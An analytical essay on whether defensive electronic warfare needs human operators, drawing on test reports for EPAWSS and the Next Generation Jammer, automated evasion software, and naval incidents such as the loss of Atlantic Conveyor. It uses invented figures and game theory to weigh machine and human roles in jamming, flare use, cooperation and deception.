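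The Eagle Passive Active Warning Survivability System (EPAWSS), which BAE Systems makes for the F-15 fighter, warns the crew of hostile radars, locates them, and responds with jamming or expendable countermeasures. The US Air Force plans to put it on 99 older F-15Es and every new F-15EX. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, BAE Systems said that EPAWSS had successfully demonstrated cognitive electronic warfare during a 2023 exercise called Northern Edge. When the main operational tests ended, the company's *Eagle Passive Active Warning Survivability System for F-15 aircraft completes operational testing* (2024) said that the tests had validated "game-changing capabilities".

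The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, was more reserved. Its *F-15 Eagle Passive Active Warning Survivability System (EPAWSS)* calls the system operationally effective in the environment where the Air Force tested it, but says its performance in modern combat environments is unknown. The flight tests couldn't show how well the jamming worked because the ranges did not represent the threats adequately and the Air Force had not collected data on how F-15s fared without EPAWSS. The jamming also performed inconsistently between the ground and flight tests, and DOT&E called it only "potentially effective".

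The office's public findings do not mention cognitive functions. They describe an Air Force squadron writing a mission data file, the library of threats and settings, for the ground tests. EPAWSS may do some learning that only the classified report discusses, but the public findings do not confirm what its manufacturer, BAE Systems, claims about an exercise.

The Next Generation Jammer Mid-Band is a pod for the Navy's EA-18G Growler. It mainly jams enemy radars to protect other aircraft, so it is only partly comparable with a system that protects its own aircraft. The Navy fielded it in December 2024 (ExecutiveGov, 2025). JED's *Next Generation Jammer Mid-Band Moves from Development to Deployment* (2025), a trade-journal article based on a presentation of the programme, reports that the pod has already been used in combat and quotes a speaker's claim that nobody else in the world has seen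 such capabilities.

In *Next Generation Jammer Mid-Band (NGJ-MB)*, its report for the 2024 financial year, DOT&E could not draw definitive conclusions about the pod's effectiveness from the tests completed by July 2024. It later found that the pod did as well as its predecessor, and sometimes better, against the threats on the test ranges, but was unsuitable for supporting operational missions, mainly because it was unreliable, as FlightGlobal reports. None of these findings concerns learning in flight. The pod uses software-based technology and can apply more jamming techniques than its predecessor, but people may have written every technique beforehand.

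Testing of learning systems also seems to be at an early stage. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says that one of the office's units was still developing cognitive and AI-driven threat models for testing cognitive electronic warfare. Such models matter because a learning jammer needs to be tested against a threat that reacts to jamming, which a recording of a radar's signal doesn't do.

### Can a jammer tell whether it worked?

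Testers with instruments on a range could not judge the jamming in EPAWSS, partly because they were missing Air Force data on what would have happened without it. The loop has the same problem in combat, where a jammer also lacks that comparison. A radar that stops tracking may simply have handed over to another one.

An invented example shows what such doubtful feedback does to learning. Suppose a response has an even chance of being one that works against a new radar. If it works, the radar visibly changes its behaviour on 70% of attempts. If it doesn't, the radar still changes on 40% of attempts, for reasons of its own. After each change the system should update its belief as follows:

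odds after = odds before × (0.7 / 0.4)

If the odds that a response works start out even, one visible change in the radar raises them to 1.75 to 1, or 64%. An attempt with no change halves the odds (0.3 / 0.6). Reaching 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, which would take an average of at least 16 attempts even for a response that works. With clearer feedback, where the radar changes on 90% of attempts if the response works and 10% if it doesn't, two or three attempts would usually be enough.

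If each attempt took a second, 16 attempts would take as long as a Mach 3 missile takes to fly 10 miles. The system could use a response before reaching 95% confidence, but its choice would be largely a guess. The example also assumes that the system is given the rate at which radars change their behaviour for other reasons. It would have to estimate this too, and would start with little data on a new radar. If several aircraft are jamming at once, each system must also work out whether its own signal or another aircraft's caused the change.

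Learning is more promising during the long approach to a defended area than in the last seconds of a missile's flight, because the jammer has more time. If a radar searches for an aircraft for ten minutes before anyone fires, the jammer has many chances to observe the radar.

A system could avoid some of this guessing if its designers had trained it on plenty of real engagements. But wartime data are scarce because countries hide their best radar modes until they need them, which is also why threat libraries have gaps. They hide their jammers too. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15 EW Suite Declared ‘Effective,’ But Full Extent of Capabilities in Combat*, testing of EPAWSS was limited partly because the Air Force didn't want to reveal the system's capabilities in the open air. Simulations can fill part of the gap, but simulated radars behave as their programmers expect, so a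 jammer trained on them may do poorly against a radar that behaves unexpectedly. Once a war begins, aircraft that survive bring their recordings home, but many of those shot down do not, so data from the most informative engagements are the most likely to be missing.

### Approving a system that changes itself

Before a fixed system goes into service, testers can examine the file it will use in combat. They may test it against too few threats, but the file will respond to the same inputs in the same way each time. A learning system may respond differently because of what it met earlier in the flight. If each attempt can produce any of ten results, six attempts can produce a million different histories, and the system might respond differently after each. Testers can try only a sample of those histories, and the system may begin its next flight from a different starting point.

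The uncertainty matters most when a mistake can harm someone else. Jammers can blind friendly radars, so a system that learns a new signal on its own could cause interference that nobody checked for.

A designer could limit this by letting the system choose only among responses that people had already tested, or by forbidding it to use certain frequencies whatever it learns. The system could also learn only when no library entry matches, leaving its responses to familiar radars unchanged. Testers can check limits like these much more easily than every possible history, but the limits make the system somewhat less universal. For example, a system restricted to 50 approved responses can match them to new threats, but it can't counter a threat that defeats all 50.

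It is doubtful that testers have the resources for this work. DOT&E says in *Test and Evaluation Resources* that quantifying the risk of AI-enabled systems requires more expertise in software integration and data analysis. According to preliminary findings by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, DOT&E has lost staff and in 2025 reduced the number of programmes it oversees. Weaker testing would also harm a fixed library, but probably less, because the library stays the same after testing.

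### Reprogramming between missions

The established alternative is for people on the ground to update the library through the cycle of analysis, programming and testing that MASS describes. They can work from an aircraft's own recordings of an unfamiliar signal and load the revised file onto every aircraft of the type. *Aircraft protection for complex threat platforms through integrated EWOS application* (Rudd-Orthner and Mihaylova, 2019) stresses how much automated defensive aids suites depend on this work, because they need mission data that are accurate, consistent across the aircraft's systems and up to date.

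People on the ground have several advantages over a jammer in flight. They can combine recordings from many aircraft, which helps with the feedback problem. They can spot an entry that would jam a friendly radar. Once they find a good response, they can share it with every crew, including those that have never met the new threat.

The obvious drawback is delay, some of which has mundane causes. DOT&E's entry on EPAWSS describes the software for assembling the system's mission data file as "hard to use and too slow" to meet updated Air Force requirements. The squadron that uses the software had documented 20 deficiencies in the current version. EPAWSS's maker says the system has demonstrated cognitive electronic warfare, but fixing the software that people use to program it might be a cheaper way to improve its response to new threats.

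Skilled people are also in short supply. A paper republished by The Republic of Agora (2025) praises two British centres for this work, the Joint Electronic Warfare Operational Support Centre and the Typhoon Mission Support Centre, but calls such capabilities scarce. It says they will need more investment and the rapid adoption of machine-learning tools. It recommends that European NATO members that want more recordings to analyse use the receivers already on aircraft not dedicated to intelligence gathering.

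Those machine-learning tools would stay on the ground. Cohort, the parent company of MASS, proposed automating the process from identifying a threat to developing a countermeasure in *EW countermeasures developed with artificial intelligence in mind* (2018). This is a vendor's proposal, but it avoids several difficulties of learning in flight. The software could try thousands of responses in simulation without endangering an aircraft, and people could test the best one before anyone relied on it. The software would still have to work from the same scarce data.

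The benefit of a jammer that learns in flight depends partly on how long reprogramming takes. Suppose that 20 flights a day meet a new radar, and that each has a 5% chance of being shot down without a suitable response and a 1% chance with one. If reprogramming takes three days, 60 flights go out unprepared and the expected loss is 3 aircraft. A learning jammer that found a suitable response on half of those flights would cut the expected loss to 1.8. Reprogramming in one day, without a learning jammer, would cut it to 1.4 over the same three days, with 1 aircraft lost on the first day and 0.2 on each of the next two.

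The learning jammer must also not perform worse against familiar radars. Suppose that another 200 flights a day meet only these radars. If learning raised their chance of being shot down by just 0.2 percentage points, through bad experiments or forgotten responses, 1.2 more aircraft would be lost over the three days, cancelling the whole saving. That is a strong reason to let the system learn only when the library has no match. However, this safeguard works only if the system recognises that a signal is new. After a false match, it would apply the old response and not experiment.

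The figures are invented, but they suggest that the two methods work better together. The jammer could improvise within tested limits during a flight and return with its recordings, and people could decide which of its discoveries to give to other aircraft. *Cognitive Electronic Warfare (EW) as a Training Aid*, an IEEE AESS lecture abstract, predicts a similar role for people. It says that research has mostly tried to reduce human intervention, but that people are more likely to move to higher-level functions than to disappear. The need for highly skilled people may even grow, it adds.

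Cook and colleagues had in mind an operator who is present when the strange signal appears, and analysts on the ground can't replace that operator. The analysts' new library entry will arrive too late to help the first crew that encounters the radar. If the jammer hasn't learned a response either, that crew must rely on measures other than jamming, such as turning away, abandoning the approach or asking another aircraft for help.

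## What does an operator add in manoeuvre, use of assets and cooperation?

Cook and colleagues thought that manoeuvre, use of assets and cooperation might need a thinking operator, for example to turn away, give up an approach or call on another aircraft. Engineers have automated much of this work since 2002, so the claim has to be judged against newer machines than the ones they knew.

### Turning and deceiving together

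Many guided missiles steer by the direction to their target. If that direction stays constant while the distance shrinks, the missile and the target will collide. If it drifts, the missile turns until the drift stops. Textbooks call the usual rule proportional navigation and write it as

a = N·V·r

where a is the missile's sideways acceleration, V is the speed at which it closes on the target, r is the rate at which the direction to the target rotates, and N is a constant, typically between 3 and 5.

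When the aircraft turns, r changes and the missile corrects for it. Most missiles can turn harder than the aircraft they chase, so turning alone often fails. A decoy alone can also fail, because a seeker that rejects a flare after a second will find the aircraft where a straight course would have taken it. If the aircraft does both, it can turn for a short period while the missile corrects for the decoy.

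The length of that period matters a great deal because the distance an aircraft moves off its original path grows with the square of the time. A fighter turning at 5 g moves about 25 metres aside in one second and 98 metres in two. If a decoy diverts the missile for two seconds, a pilot who begins the turn as the decoy leaves gains 98 metres, but one who begins a second late gains only 25. A helicopter accelerating sideways at 1 g gains 20 metres or 5 in the same two cases. Real aircraft also need time to roll into a turn, which makes a late start even worse.

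A badly chosen turn can spoil a countermeasure by putting the aircraft's own body between a laser jammer and the missile, or by carrying the aircraft in the same direction as its flares. Ships have a similar problem, though it develops more slowly. According to *Atlantic Conveyor*, an online reconstruction that draws on research by Gordon Brooks, British carrier captains in the Falklands War of 1982 followed official advice to point their ships at an incoming missile. A ship seen end-on gives a much smaller radar echo than one seen side-on, so the missile is more likely to home in on a large cloud of chaff nearby.

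If timing were all that mattered, a computer should fly the evasive turn, because it can start the turn and release the decoy at the same instant, while a pilot has to notice the warning and react. The pilot's advantage is in judging which turns are safe given the hills, the fuel and the other aircraft nearby, though a modern fighter also has most of that information in digital form, as a terrain map, a fuel reading and its wingmen's positions over a data link. The computer is most likely to lack more unusual information, such as a power line put up last week or a crewman hanging from a rescue helicopter's winch cable.

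### What software can already fly

There is good evidence for automating terrain avoidance. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which entered US service in 2014, continually calculates the path of an emergency climb and compares it with a stored map of the ground. When that path would barely clear the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g. Its designers' first requirement was that it do no harm, their second that it stay out of the pilot's way, and their third that it prevent collisions. It therefore acts later than a pilot who had seen the danger would have, and the pilot can override it. The US Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had passed out in hard turns and would have died if the system had waited for their consent.

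Missile evasion is harder to automate in this way. The ground doesn't move, and an aircraft can nearly always avoid it by climbing, so the system can safely wait until a crash is almost certain. But a missile follows its target through the turn, and waiting for certainty uses up the time in which a turn would help. Evading a missile can also conflict with avoiding the ground, since a descending turn behind a hill may hide an aircraft from a radar but bring it dangerously close to the ground. A designer would probably give priority to avoiding the ground, because terrain maps are more reliable than missile alarms, which are often false.

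Software can now fly much more varied manoeuvres than an emergency climb. The X-62A is an F-16 modified so that a computer can fly it. DARPA and the US Air Force announced in April 2024 that machine-learning software had flown it in a dogfight against a crewed F-16 in September 2023. Over 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and, by the official account, did not have to take over during the dogfights. The announcement gave no score, and nobody fired a missile. The flights are good evidence that learned software can fly hard turns close to another aircraft without breaking safety rules. They provide little evidence about whether it can escape a missile, which closes much faster than a fighter and is not bound by safety rules.

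Researchers have trained software to evade missiles too, but mostly in simulation. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program flies thousands of simulated encounters and adjusts its behaviour according to a score that, for example, rewards survival and penalises being hit. The simulated missile often follows proportional navigation, and the program often receives the missile's exact position and speed. A real missile warner provides much less information. An ultraviolet sensor mainly gives the missile's direction, and cannot detect it after the rocket motor burns out. A program trained on perfect data may have learned to time its turn from a distance that no sensor on the aircraft can measure.

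Flight tests can't easily close that gap, because live missiles and target aircraft are expensive. A learned evasion program with a 26% chance of being hit by each missile would still survive ten live shots about one time in 20 (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a 1% chance of a hit with the same 95% confidence would take about 300 shots without a hit. Simulation can supply 300 shots, but the result would then apply to the simulated missile and not necessarily to the real one.

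A program scored only on surviving the missile is not rewarded for saving the fuel needed to get home or for staying out of a wingman's path. Designers can add a penalty for each of these failures, but they must decide how large to make it. For example, they must decide how much extra risk from the missile to accept to avoid a one-in-a-hundred chance of colliding with a friendly aircraft. Pilots make such judgements too, often badly and in a hurry, but they can consider factors that the designers left out of the score.

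In the last seconds before a missile would hit a fighter, a computer that combines the turn with the countermeasure will probably do better than a pilot, once testers can try it against a realistic missile. The pilot's knowledge is more useful earlier, for choosing the height and route, and for switching off automatic turns while someone is on a helicopter's winch.

### Sixty flares and a four-hour flight

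As the winch example shows, the mission limits manoeuvre. It also limits the use of countermeasures. A helicopter with 60 flares and a dispenser that releases six at a time can respond ten times. If the missile warner raises two false alarms an hour and the dispenser responds to each, a four-hour flight uses eight responses on false alarms and leaves two for real missiles.

A reserve of two can run out, because false alarms don't come at regular intervals. If they occur at random and average two an hour, the number in four hours follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 8. The chance of ten or more is then 28%, and that many would leave the helicopter with no flares even though nobody had fired at it.

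A program can ration the flares, for instance by releasing three at a time, but the right ration depends on where the danger is. Suppose exactly one real missile will come, six flares defeat it 90% of the time and three flares 70%, and a helicopter without flares is always hit. The table gives the helicopter's chance of surviving, based on invented figures like those in the earlier examples.

| Release plan | Missile comes after 2 hours | Missile comes at the end of 4 hours |
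|---|---|---|
| Six flares every time | 89% | 64% |
| Three flares every time | 70% | 70% |
| Three at first, six on the final approach | 70% | 90% |

Saving flares for the last landing site raises the chance of survival from 64% to 90% if the enemy is waiting there, but lowers it from 89% to 70% if the missile comes halfway through the flight. Choosing between the plans aboard the helicopter requires an estimate of where the enemy is. Intelligence staff can supply one before take-off, and a program can store it. But if a radio call sends the helicopter to a different landing site, somebody has to change the plan, and the crew may be the only people who have heard the call.

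Scarcity also affects whether the system should consult the crew about each release. Under the rule given earlier, consulting becomes worthwhile when a false response means a loss of about 169, on a scale where a hit is a loss of 1,000. A wasted flare was counted as a loss of only 1, but a flare that the crew may need later is worth more. Suppose a missile is certain to come at the end of the flight. With ten responses left and four hours to go, wasting one lowers the chance of survival by about 11 percentage points, a loss of 112, so the dispenser should still release without consulting the crew. With two responses left and an hour to go, wasting one lowers it by about 24 points, a loss of 244, so the system should consult the crew if the missile is far enough away to leave time. If the chance of meeting a missile at all is one in ten, these losses fall to 11 and 24, and the system should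 never consult the crew.

A computer could do this arithmetic faster than a pilot. It could count the flares, estimate the false-alarm rate during the flight, and adjust the ration. Rationing is therefore weak support for Cook and colleagues if it means having a person decide on each flare.

Their case is better when a crew must decide whether to go on. Suppose the crew has two responses left, and continuing adds a 1% chance of losing the helicopter and the five people aboard. The crew should probably turn back if the cargo is spare parts, but many crews would continue if it is blood for a soldier who will otherwise die. A program might calculate the 1%, but it can't work out the value of the delivery from its sensors. A commander could write a rule beforehand, such as turning back with fewer than three responses unless a life depends on the flight. Such a rule will cover the common cases,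 but a crew must still recognise when it is in one of them.

### Machine recommendations for commanders

Software has also begun to recommend which aircraft to use for which tasks. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which battle managers worked with and without software that recommended plans. Battle managers direct many aircraft from a control room or a command aircraft, assigning them to tasks and targets. The Air Force says that in the second experiment the software produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and offered 30 times as many options as teams working without it.

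Having thirty times as many options may not be a benefit, since somebody has to read them or trust a ranking. The third experiment is more informative. The Air Force reported that 97% of the best software's solutions were viable and tactically valid, while people without such help took about 19 minutes and only 48% of their options met that standard. This large gap contradicts the assumption that planning the use of assets is naturally a human task. But the 97% figure is for the best of several products, and the service that judged the plans was also promoting the technology. People had also defined the problems and the standard for a valid plan in advance.

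The experiments tested battle management, and none of the software had to defend an aircraft against a missile. A battle manager who spends 19 minutes on a plan has more time than any crew described here. The results therefore apply to defensive electronic warfare mainly at the planning stage, when someone must decide which aircraft will carry jammers and which they will protect. Software that proposes valid plans in seconds would be valuable there. It would also leave a person enough time to reject a plan, whereas a crew has less time to overrule a flare dispenser.

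### The loss of Atlantic Conveyor

Deciding whom to protect becomes difficult when one ship's defence endangers another. On 25 May 1982 two Argentine naval aircraft fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the British carrier group east of the Falkland Islands. The missiles hit *Atlantic Conveyor*, a merchant ship carrying helicopters and stores. According to the brief official despatch in The London Gazette (1982), the force received a short warning, the ships took suitable countermeasures, and the *Conveyor* caught fire and her crew abandoned her an hour after the attack. Three naval ratings and nine merchant seamen died, including the captain, Ian North.

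The despatch does not mention decoying. *Soviet Military Science and Falklands Conflict* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1986) recounts the Soviet version of events, in which chaff saved the carrier HMS *Hermes* but led to the loss of the *Conveyor*, four miles away. The Soviets concluded that every ship needs to be able to defend itself. An archive's summary of a British report from *Hermes* (Ministry of Defence, *Falklands*) also says the missiles were fired at the carrier, but does not explain why they hit another ship.

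The reconstruction in *Atlantic Conveyor* is much more detailed and gives chaff a smaller part. The attack came as a surprise. British special forces saw the aircraft take off, but staff ruled out a strike on the carriers because they calculated that the aircraft could not fly that far. The staff did not know that Argentina had adapted the aircraft to refuel in flight. When the pilots switched on their radars to look for targets, the destroyer HMS Exeter and then the frigate HMS Ambuscade detected them. Ambuscade and Hermes lay on the same line from the attackers, so each captain thought his own ship was the target. Both ships fired chaff, which a strong wind carried to the north-east.

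About five miles from where *Hermes* had been, the missiles switched on their own radars. By this account, the chaff may have distracted them at first, but after passing *Ambuscade* they appeared to search for a new target. *Hermes* and the *Conveyor* were ahead of them. *Hermes* had turned end-on, while the *Conveyor* was almost side-on and so gave the larger echo. Witnesses on the bridge of *Hermes* saw the missiles head for the carrier's bows and swerve away at the last moment.

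The *Conveyor* should have been end-on to the missiles too. They were coming from a bearing of 310 degrees. Captain North could not point his bows at them because the ship carried a large store of cluster bombs forward, so he needed to show them his stern on a course of 130. He was steering 170, and a turn of 40 degrees to port would have been enough. *Hermes* instead ordered him to turn to port onto 040, at right angles to the missiles' path.

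Brooks considers four explanations for the turn, including an attempt to hide the *Conveyor* downwind among the chaff and the deliberate use of her as a spare target, but favours a simple mistake. In this plausible but unproven account, someone on *Hermes* meant "port 40 degrees" and the *Conveyor* received "port, course 040". Admiral Sandy Woodward, who commanded the carrier group, agreed that the turn was wrong and said that he would have countermanded it. The captain of *Hermes*, Lin Middleton, could not explain it either. Both men had reason to deny that anyone had sacrificed the *Conveyor*, but nobody familiar with how the task force worked seems to have believed that she was sacrificed.

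People chose to fire the chaff and ordered the turn, so the case was not a failure of automatic countermeasures. If anything, it is evidence against relying on people for cooperation. They had about three minutes, far more than the crews in the 2009 simulation, and apparently still sent a merchant ship the wrong way. A computer that sent the course over a data link would be very unlikely to confuse a turn of 40 degrees with a heading of 040.

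Yet a computer would have needed information about the cluster bombs. Without it, the computer might have ordered the *Conveyor* to turn her bows towards the missiles, as the carriers did. North knew about the bombs but did not have the missiles' bearing. The officers on *Hermes* had the bearing but did not pass it on, perhaps because giving an order was quicker. The ship needed both facts in one place, which a short conversation or a well-designed link could have provided.

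An automatic system confined to *Hermes* would have done no better than her officers. To protect the *Conveyor* as well, a system would need the positions of the other ships and some measure of what each was worth. Woodward had written that he was prepared to lose a tanker or a large merchant ship if that saved a carrier, so he already had a ranking in mind. But a ship's worth can change within days. Hansard (1982) records that eight Sea Harriers and a Chinook had left the *Conveyor* before the attack, while three Chinooks and six Wessex helicopters went down with her. *Atlantic Conveyor* puts the loss at ten helicopters, and the Soviet account at 15. On any of these counts, a system that used a fixed value for "merchant ship" would have undervalued her, first by leaving out the fighters and then by leaving out the helicopters that the marines ashore needed.

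The *Conveyor* is also an unusual case. On 30 May, Argentine aircraft again attacked the carrier group with Exocets, and according to The London Gazette the missiles missed and exploded harmlessly. A missile that loses its target over open sea will usually hit nothing. The risk that it hits another ship is higher in a close formation, especially one that includes ships with no countermeasures of their own.

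### When one ship's chaff is another ship's target

In February 1991 the American battleship USS Missouri was shelling an Iraqi-held island off Kuwait with several other warships nearby, including the frigate USS Jarrett. Jarrett's Phalanx gun was set to engage incoming missiles automatically. When Missouri fired chaff, the gun fired at the chaff and hit the battleship.

The fullest official account is in the US Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents*. Jarrett was two to three miles away, and Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the ship. Most had lost nearly all their energy and bounced off, but one went through a thin metal bulkhead and an empty guest cabin. Nobody was hurt. According to the account, the gun "malfunctioned", and the incident happened during a real attack in which the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down an Iraqi Silkworm missile.

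The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places the incident later, after Gloucester had left. In this version, HMS Exeter's crew saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up and warned the other ships of a probable missile. Missouri's chaff fell between the two American ships, and Jarrett's automatic gun locked on to it. If this account is right, the incident began when people mistook smoke for a sign of a missile, and the automatic gun then caused the damage.

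Whether the gun malfunctioned depends on what one expects of it. It was supposed to fire at missiles and it fired at chaff, which any user would call a failure. But chaff is made to produce false radar echoes, and the gun aimed by radar. It may have worked as its designers intended, with no means of detecting that a friendly ship had just launched chaff in front of it.

Chaff was still worth firing in such circumstances. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm* says that flares and chaff confused the real Silkworm, which passed close behind the battleship before Gloucester shot it down. Each ship's defence was reasonable, but using both at once without coordination caused the trouble.

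An operator on Jarrett who had to approve each burst might have stopped this one, knowing that Missouri lay beyond the chaff, but would have had only seconds to approve fire against a real missile. Missouri was about 270 metres long, and at two to three miles she took up less than 5 degrees of Jarrett's horizon. A less restrictive remedy would have been to keep the gun from firing automatically across a 10-degree sector around her, which would have left it free over 97% of the horizon. The sector would have to move as the ships moved, which a computer can manage better than a person if it has both positions. An officer would also have to accept that the gun would not fire at a missile coming in over Missouri.

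Alternatively, Missouri's launcher could send a signal each time it fired chaff, and Jarrett's gun could ignore new echoes there for a few seconds. Both remedies would work without a person acting during the attack, but somebody would have to foresee the problem. In 1991 the people who set the gun to automatic either had not foreseen it or had judged the risk acceptable. Human control of the firing doesn't ensure cooperation either. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports that the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two jets from the carrier they were escorting and shot one down. The investigation found that the captain had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it.

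### Jamming one's own side

Jamming creates the same conflict without any visible damage. Suppose two aircraft are flying together and a radar threatens the first. Jamming cuts the first aircraft's chance of being shot down from 10% to 4%, but it also drowns out the second aircraft's warning receiver, raising the second aircraft's chance of being shot down from 2% to 12%. A system that protects only the first aircraft will jam, even though this raises the pair's expected loss from 0.12 aircraft to 0.16.

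Now suppose the first aircraft is a transport with 30 soldiers aboard, the second is a drone, and a commander values the transport at ten times the drone. With the physics unchanged, jamming now cuts the expected loss from 1.02 to 0.52 times the value of the drone, so the system should jam.

Intersec similarly argues that, for software, protecting one's own use of the radio spectrum and attacking an enemy's are the same kind of problem with different objectives, and that people do worst when they must handle both at once, along with radar and communications. This is probably right. An operator who wants to jam a radar without cutting off a wingman's radio must find a frequency, direction, power and time that suit everyone, and a computer can search those combinations far faster. But the software needs an objective that includes protecting the wingman's radio link, and it needs the wingman's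 frequencies, which an aircraft from an allied air force may not share.

The division of work is clearer in networks of jamming drones, where the human operator has to leave the individual transmissions to software. A jammer's signal travels one way to the radar and weakens with the square of the distance, so a drone at a tenth of the distance needs only a hundredth of the power for the same effect. Several small drones near a radar could therefore replace one large aircraft standing far off, and no one would die if one were lost. If the drones are to present the radar with one consistent false target, a timing error of a tenth of a microsecond puts part of it 15 metres out of place, and people can't coordinate that precisely by voice or by hand.

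An operator can still decide which aircraft the drones will protect, which frequencies they must not jam and how many drones to risk on the mission. To change any of these decisions during the flight, the operator needs a radio link, which jamming by the drones or the enemy can disrupt. If the link fails, the drones can keep jamming, fall silent or fly home. If they keep jamming, they may disrupt friendly forces that have since arrived, but if they fall silent, they may expose the aircraft that depended on them. Someone therefore has to choose before take-off what the drones will do if the link fails.

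## Are automated systems weak at deception and surprise?

An enemy who can guess what jamming drones are instructed to do when their radio link fails can use that knowledge against them. Cook and colleagues wrote that deception and surprise "may be" less effectively represented in automated systems, but they allowed that such systems could embody them. One program that fools one opponent therefore doesn't refute their claim. For defensive electronic warfare, the question is whether machines are enough worse at deception than human operators to justify the delay that operators add.

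The claim that automated systems are weak at deception and surprise covers four distinct abilities: being unpredictable, so that the enemy doesn't know what to prepare for; planting a false belief, for example about which of two radar echoes is the ship; inventing a ruse the enemy has never met; and resisting the enemy's own deceptions. A machine that chooses its actions at random has the first ability but none of the others, so the evidence for each needs to be considered separately.

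### A game with two responses

Suppose an aircraft has two responses to a missile, A and B. The missile's programmers can prepare it to beat either response, but not both. The invented figures below are the aircraft's chances of surviving.

| | Missile prepared for A | Missile prepared for B |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft uses A | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Aircraft uses B | 0.8 | 0.4 |

If the aircraft always uses A, the enemy will eventually notice and prepare for A, and the chance of survival will fall to 0.3. Always using B guarantees 0.4, which is the best that any fixed choice can do. Now suppose the aircraft picks A at random with probability p. Its chance of survival is

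0.3p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.5p if the missile is prepared for A

0.9p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.5p if the missile is prepared for B

Increasing p lowers one of these and raises the other, so the guarantee is highest when they are equal. Both are 0.6 at p = 0.4. Game theorists call choosing at random in this way a mixed strategy. Even an enemy who knows that it uses A 40% of the time can't push the aircraft's chance of survival below 0.6, because knowing the mix doesn't reveal the next choice. The aircraft can't guarantee more than 0.6, because an enemy who prepares for A and B equally often holds it to that.

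The order also has to be random. An aircraft that repeated the cycle A, B, B, A, B would have the right proportions, but an enemy who worked out the cycle could prepare for the right response every time. The aircraft's chance of survival would drop to 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.36, which is worse than using B every time.

A computer can follow the mix exactly by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and using A if the number is below 0.4. The designers must ensure that the random number generator doesn't restart from the same place each time someone switches it on. They also need the figures in the table, which come from trials that may not be realistic, but moderate errors do limited damage. If A's true chance against a prepared missile were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the 40% mix would still guarantee a chance of 0.52, while a designer who knew the true figure could guarantee only 0.57.

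Choosing responses at random helps against the people who program the enemy's next missiles, since they can study the aircraft's habits, but not against a missile already in flight, because there is no time to study those habits during the engagement. Random choice is also pointless when one response is better than the others whatever the enemy has prepared for, and an automatic suite should then use that response.

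### People make poor dice

When people try to produce a random series, they usually switch too often and even out the totals too soon. According to *The Rock–Paper–Scissors Game* (2019), a research review, the brain performs poorly at randomisation tasks, and people may not be conscious of any mix of moves they are trying to follow. In *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, Brown and Rosenthal (1990) re-examined an earlier laboratory experiment on a game with a known best mix. They found strong serial correlation, meaning that players' choices depended on earlier play. Several players were responding to their opponents' past moves. Players came no closer to the best mix as they gained experience.

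The two-response game gives an idea of how much avoiding repetition can reduce a pilot's chance of survival. Suppose a pilot uses A 40% of the time overall but follows one A with another only 20% of the time. To keep the overall share at 40%, the pilot must follow B with A 53% of the time. An enemy who has noticed this prepares for B after every A and for A after every B. The pilot's chance of survival falls from 0.6 to about 0.52, even though the overall proportions of A and B are still optimal.

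People also choose their options in the wrong proportions. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) describes an experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt in which two players each chose between two options and one player wanted to match the other. The researchers raised that player's prize for one of the two matches. In theory, the player should still have chosen each option half the time, because an opponent who expects the player to go for the larger prize will avoid that option. But 96% of the subjects chose the option with the larger prize.

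The same trap exists in the aircraft's game. If engineers improved A so that it always worked against a missile prepared for B, raising its success probability from 0.9 to 1, the aircraft should reduce its use of A from 40% of the time to 36%, because the enemy now has more reason to prepare for A. Most crews would presumably use an improved countermeasure more often.

Foster notes, however, that professional tennis players and footballers taking penalties come closer to the best mix than laboratory subjects do, though tennis players' serves still depend too much on their previous ones. People may also become harder to predict when someone is exploiting them. Kim, Ohara and Kurokawa (2026), in *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness*, analysed 108 matches of rock-paper-scissors between people. When one player responded to a bias in the other's recent moves, the other's later moves tended to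 become more varied. A few players produced more complex sequences than anyone had against a random-number generator. But the study had only nine participants, and they could learn from losing a round more easily than a pilot could learn from losing an aircraft.

An ordinary program with a random-number generator therefore beats a person at being unpredictable, but not every kind of artificial intelligence does. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked large language models, the software behind chatbots, to answer "1" with a probability of 49% and "0" otherwise. The models answered "0" nearly every time. Foster tested six later models, and none could reliably follow a stated probability unaided. When he let them draw random numbers, their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3.

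However, the models did not learn from the random numbers which mix to use. In a version of the Goeree and Holt game, some stopped drawing numbers once the prize was large and chose the option that offered it. One of them, Gemma 4, drew a number in only 7% of those decisions. An opponent who had studied the models' choices could have earned roughly 4 to 14% more than the theoretical value against four of the six. A flare dispenser does not need a language model, but a planning staff might well ask one to suggest routes or timings. Anyone with access to the same model could then make a fair guess at its suggestions.

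### Bluffing by arithmetic

Deception differs from unpredictability in that it makes the enemy believe something untrue rather than leaving them uncertain. It may not require an understanding of other minds, since poker players have long known that arithmetic gives the best rate of bluffing.

In a simplified poker hand, the pot already holds 1 unit. A player has either a certain winner or a certain loser, with equal probability, and may bet 1 more unit. The opponent can't see the card and must call the bet or fold. If the player bets only on winners, the opponent learns to fold every time, and the player wins the pot half the time, for an average of 0.5 units. If the player also bets on half of the losers, one bet in three is a bluff. Calling then wins the opponent 2 units a third of the time and loses 1 unit two thirds of the time, for an average of zero. The player's average rises to 0.75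 units whether the opponent calls or folds.

A program can learn to bluff without any concept of belief. If it plays against itself and shifts towards whatever wins, it will start to bluff, because players who never bluff win less. The same reasoning applies to decoys. If a fleet deployed decoys only when a carrier was present, the decoys would reveal that a carrier was nearby, so the fleet should sometimes deploy them without one.

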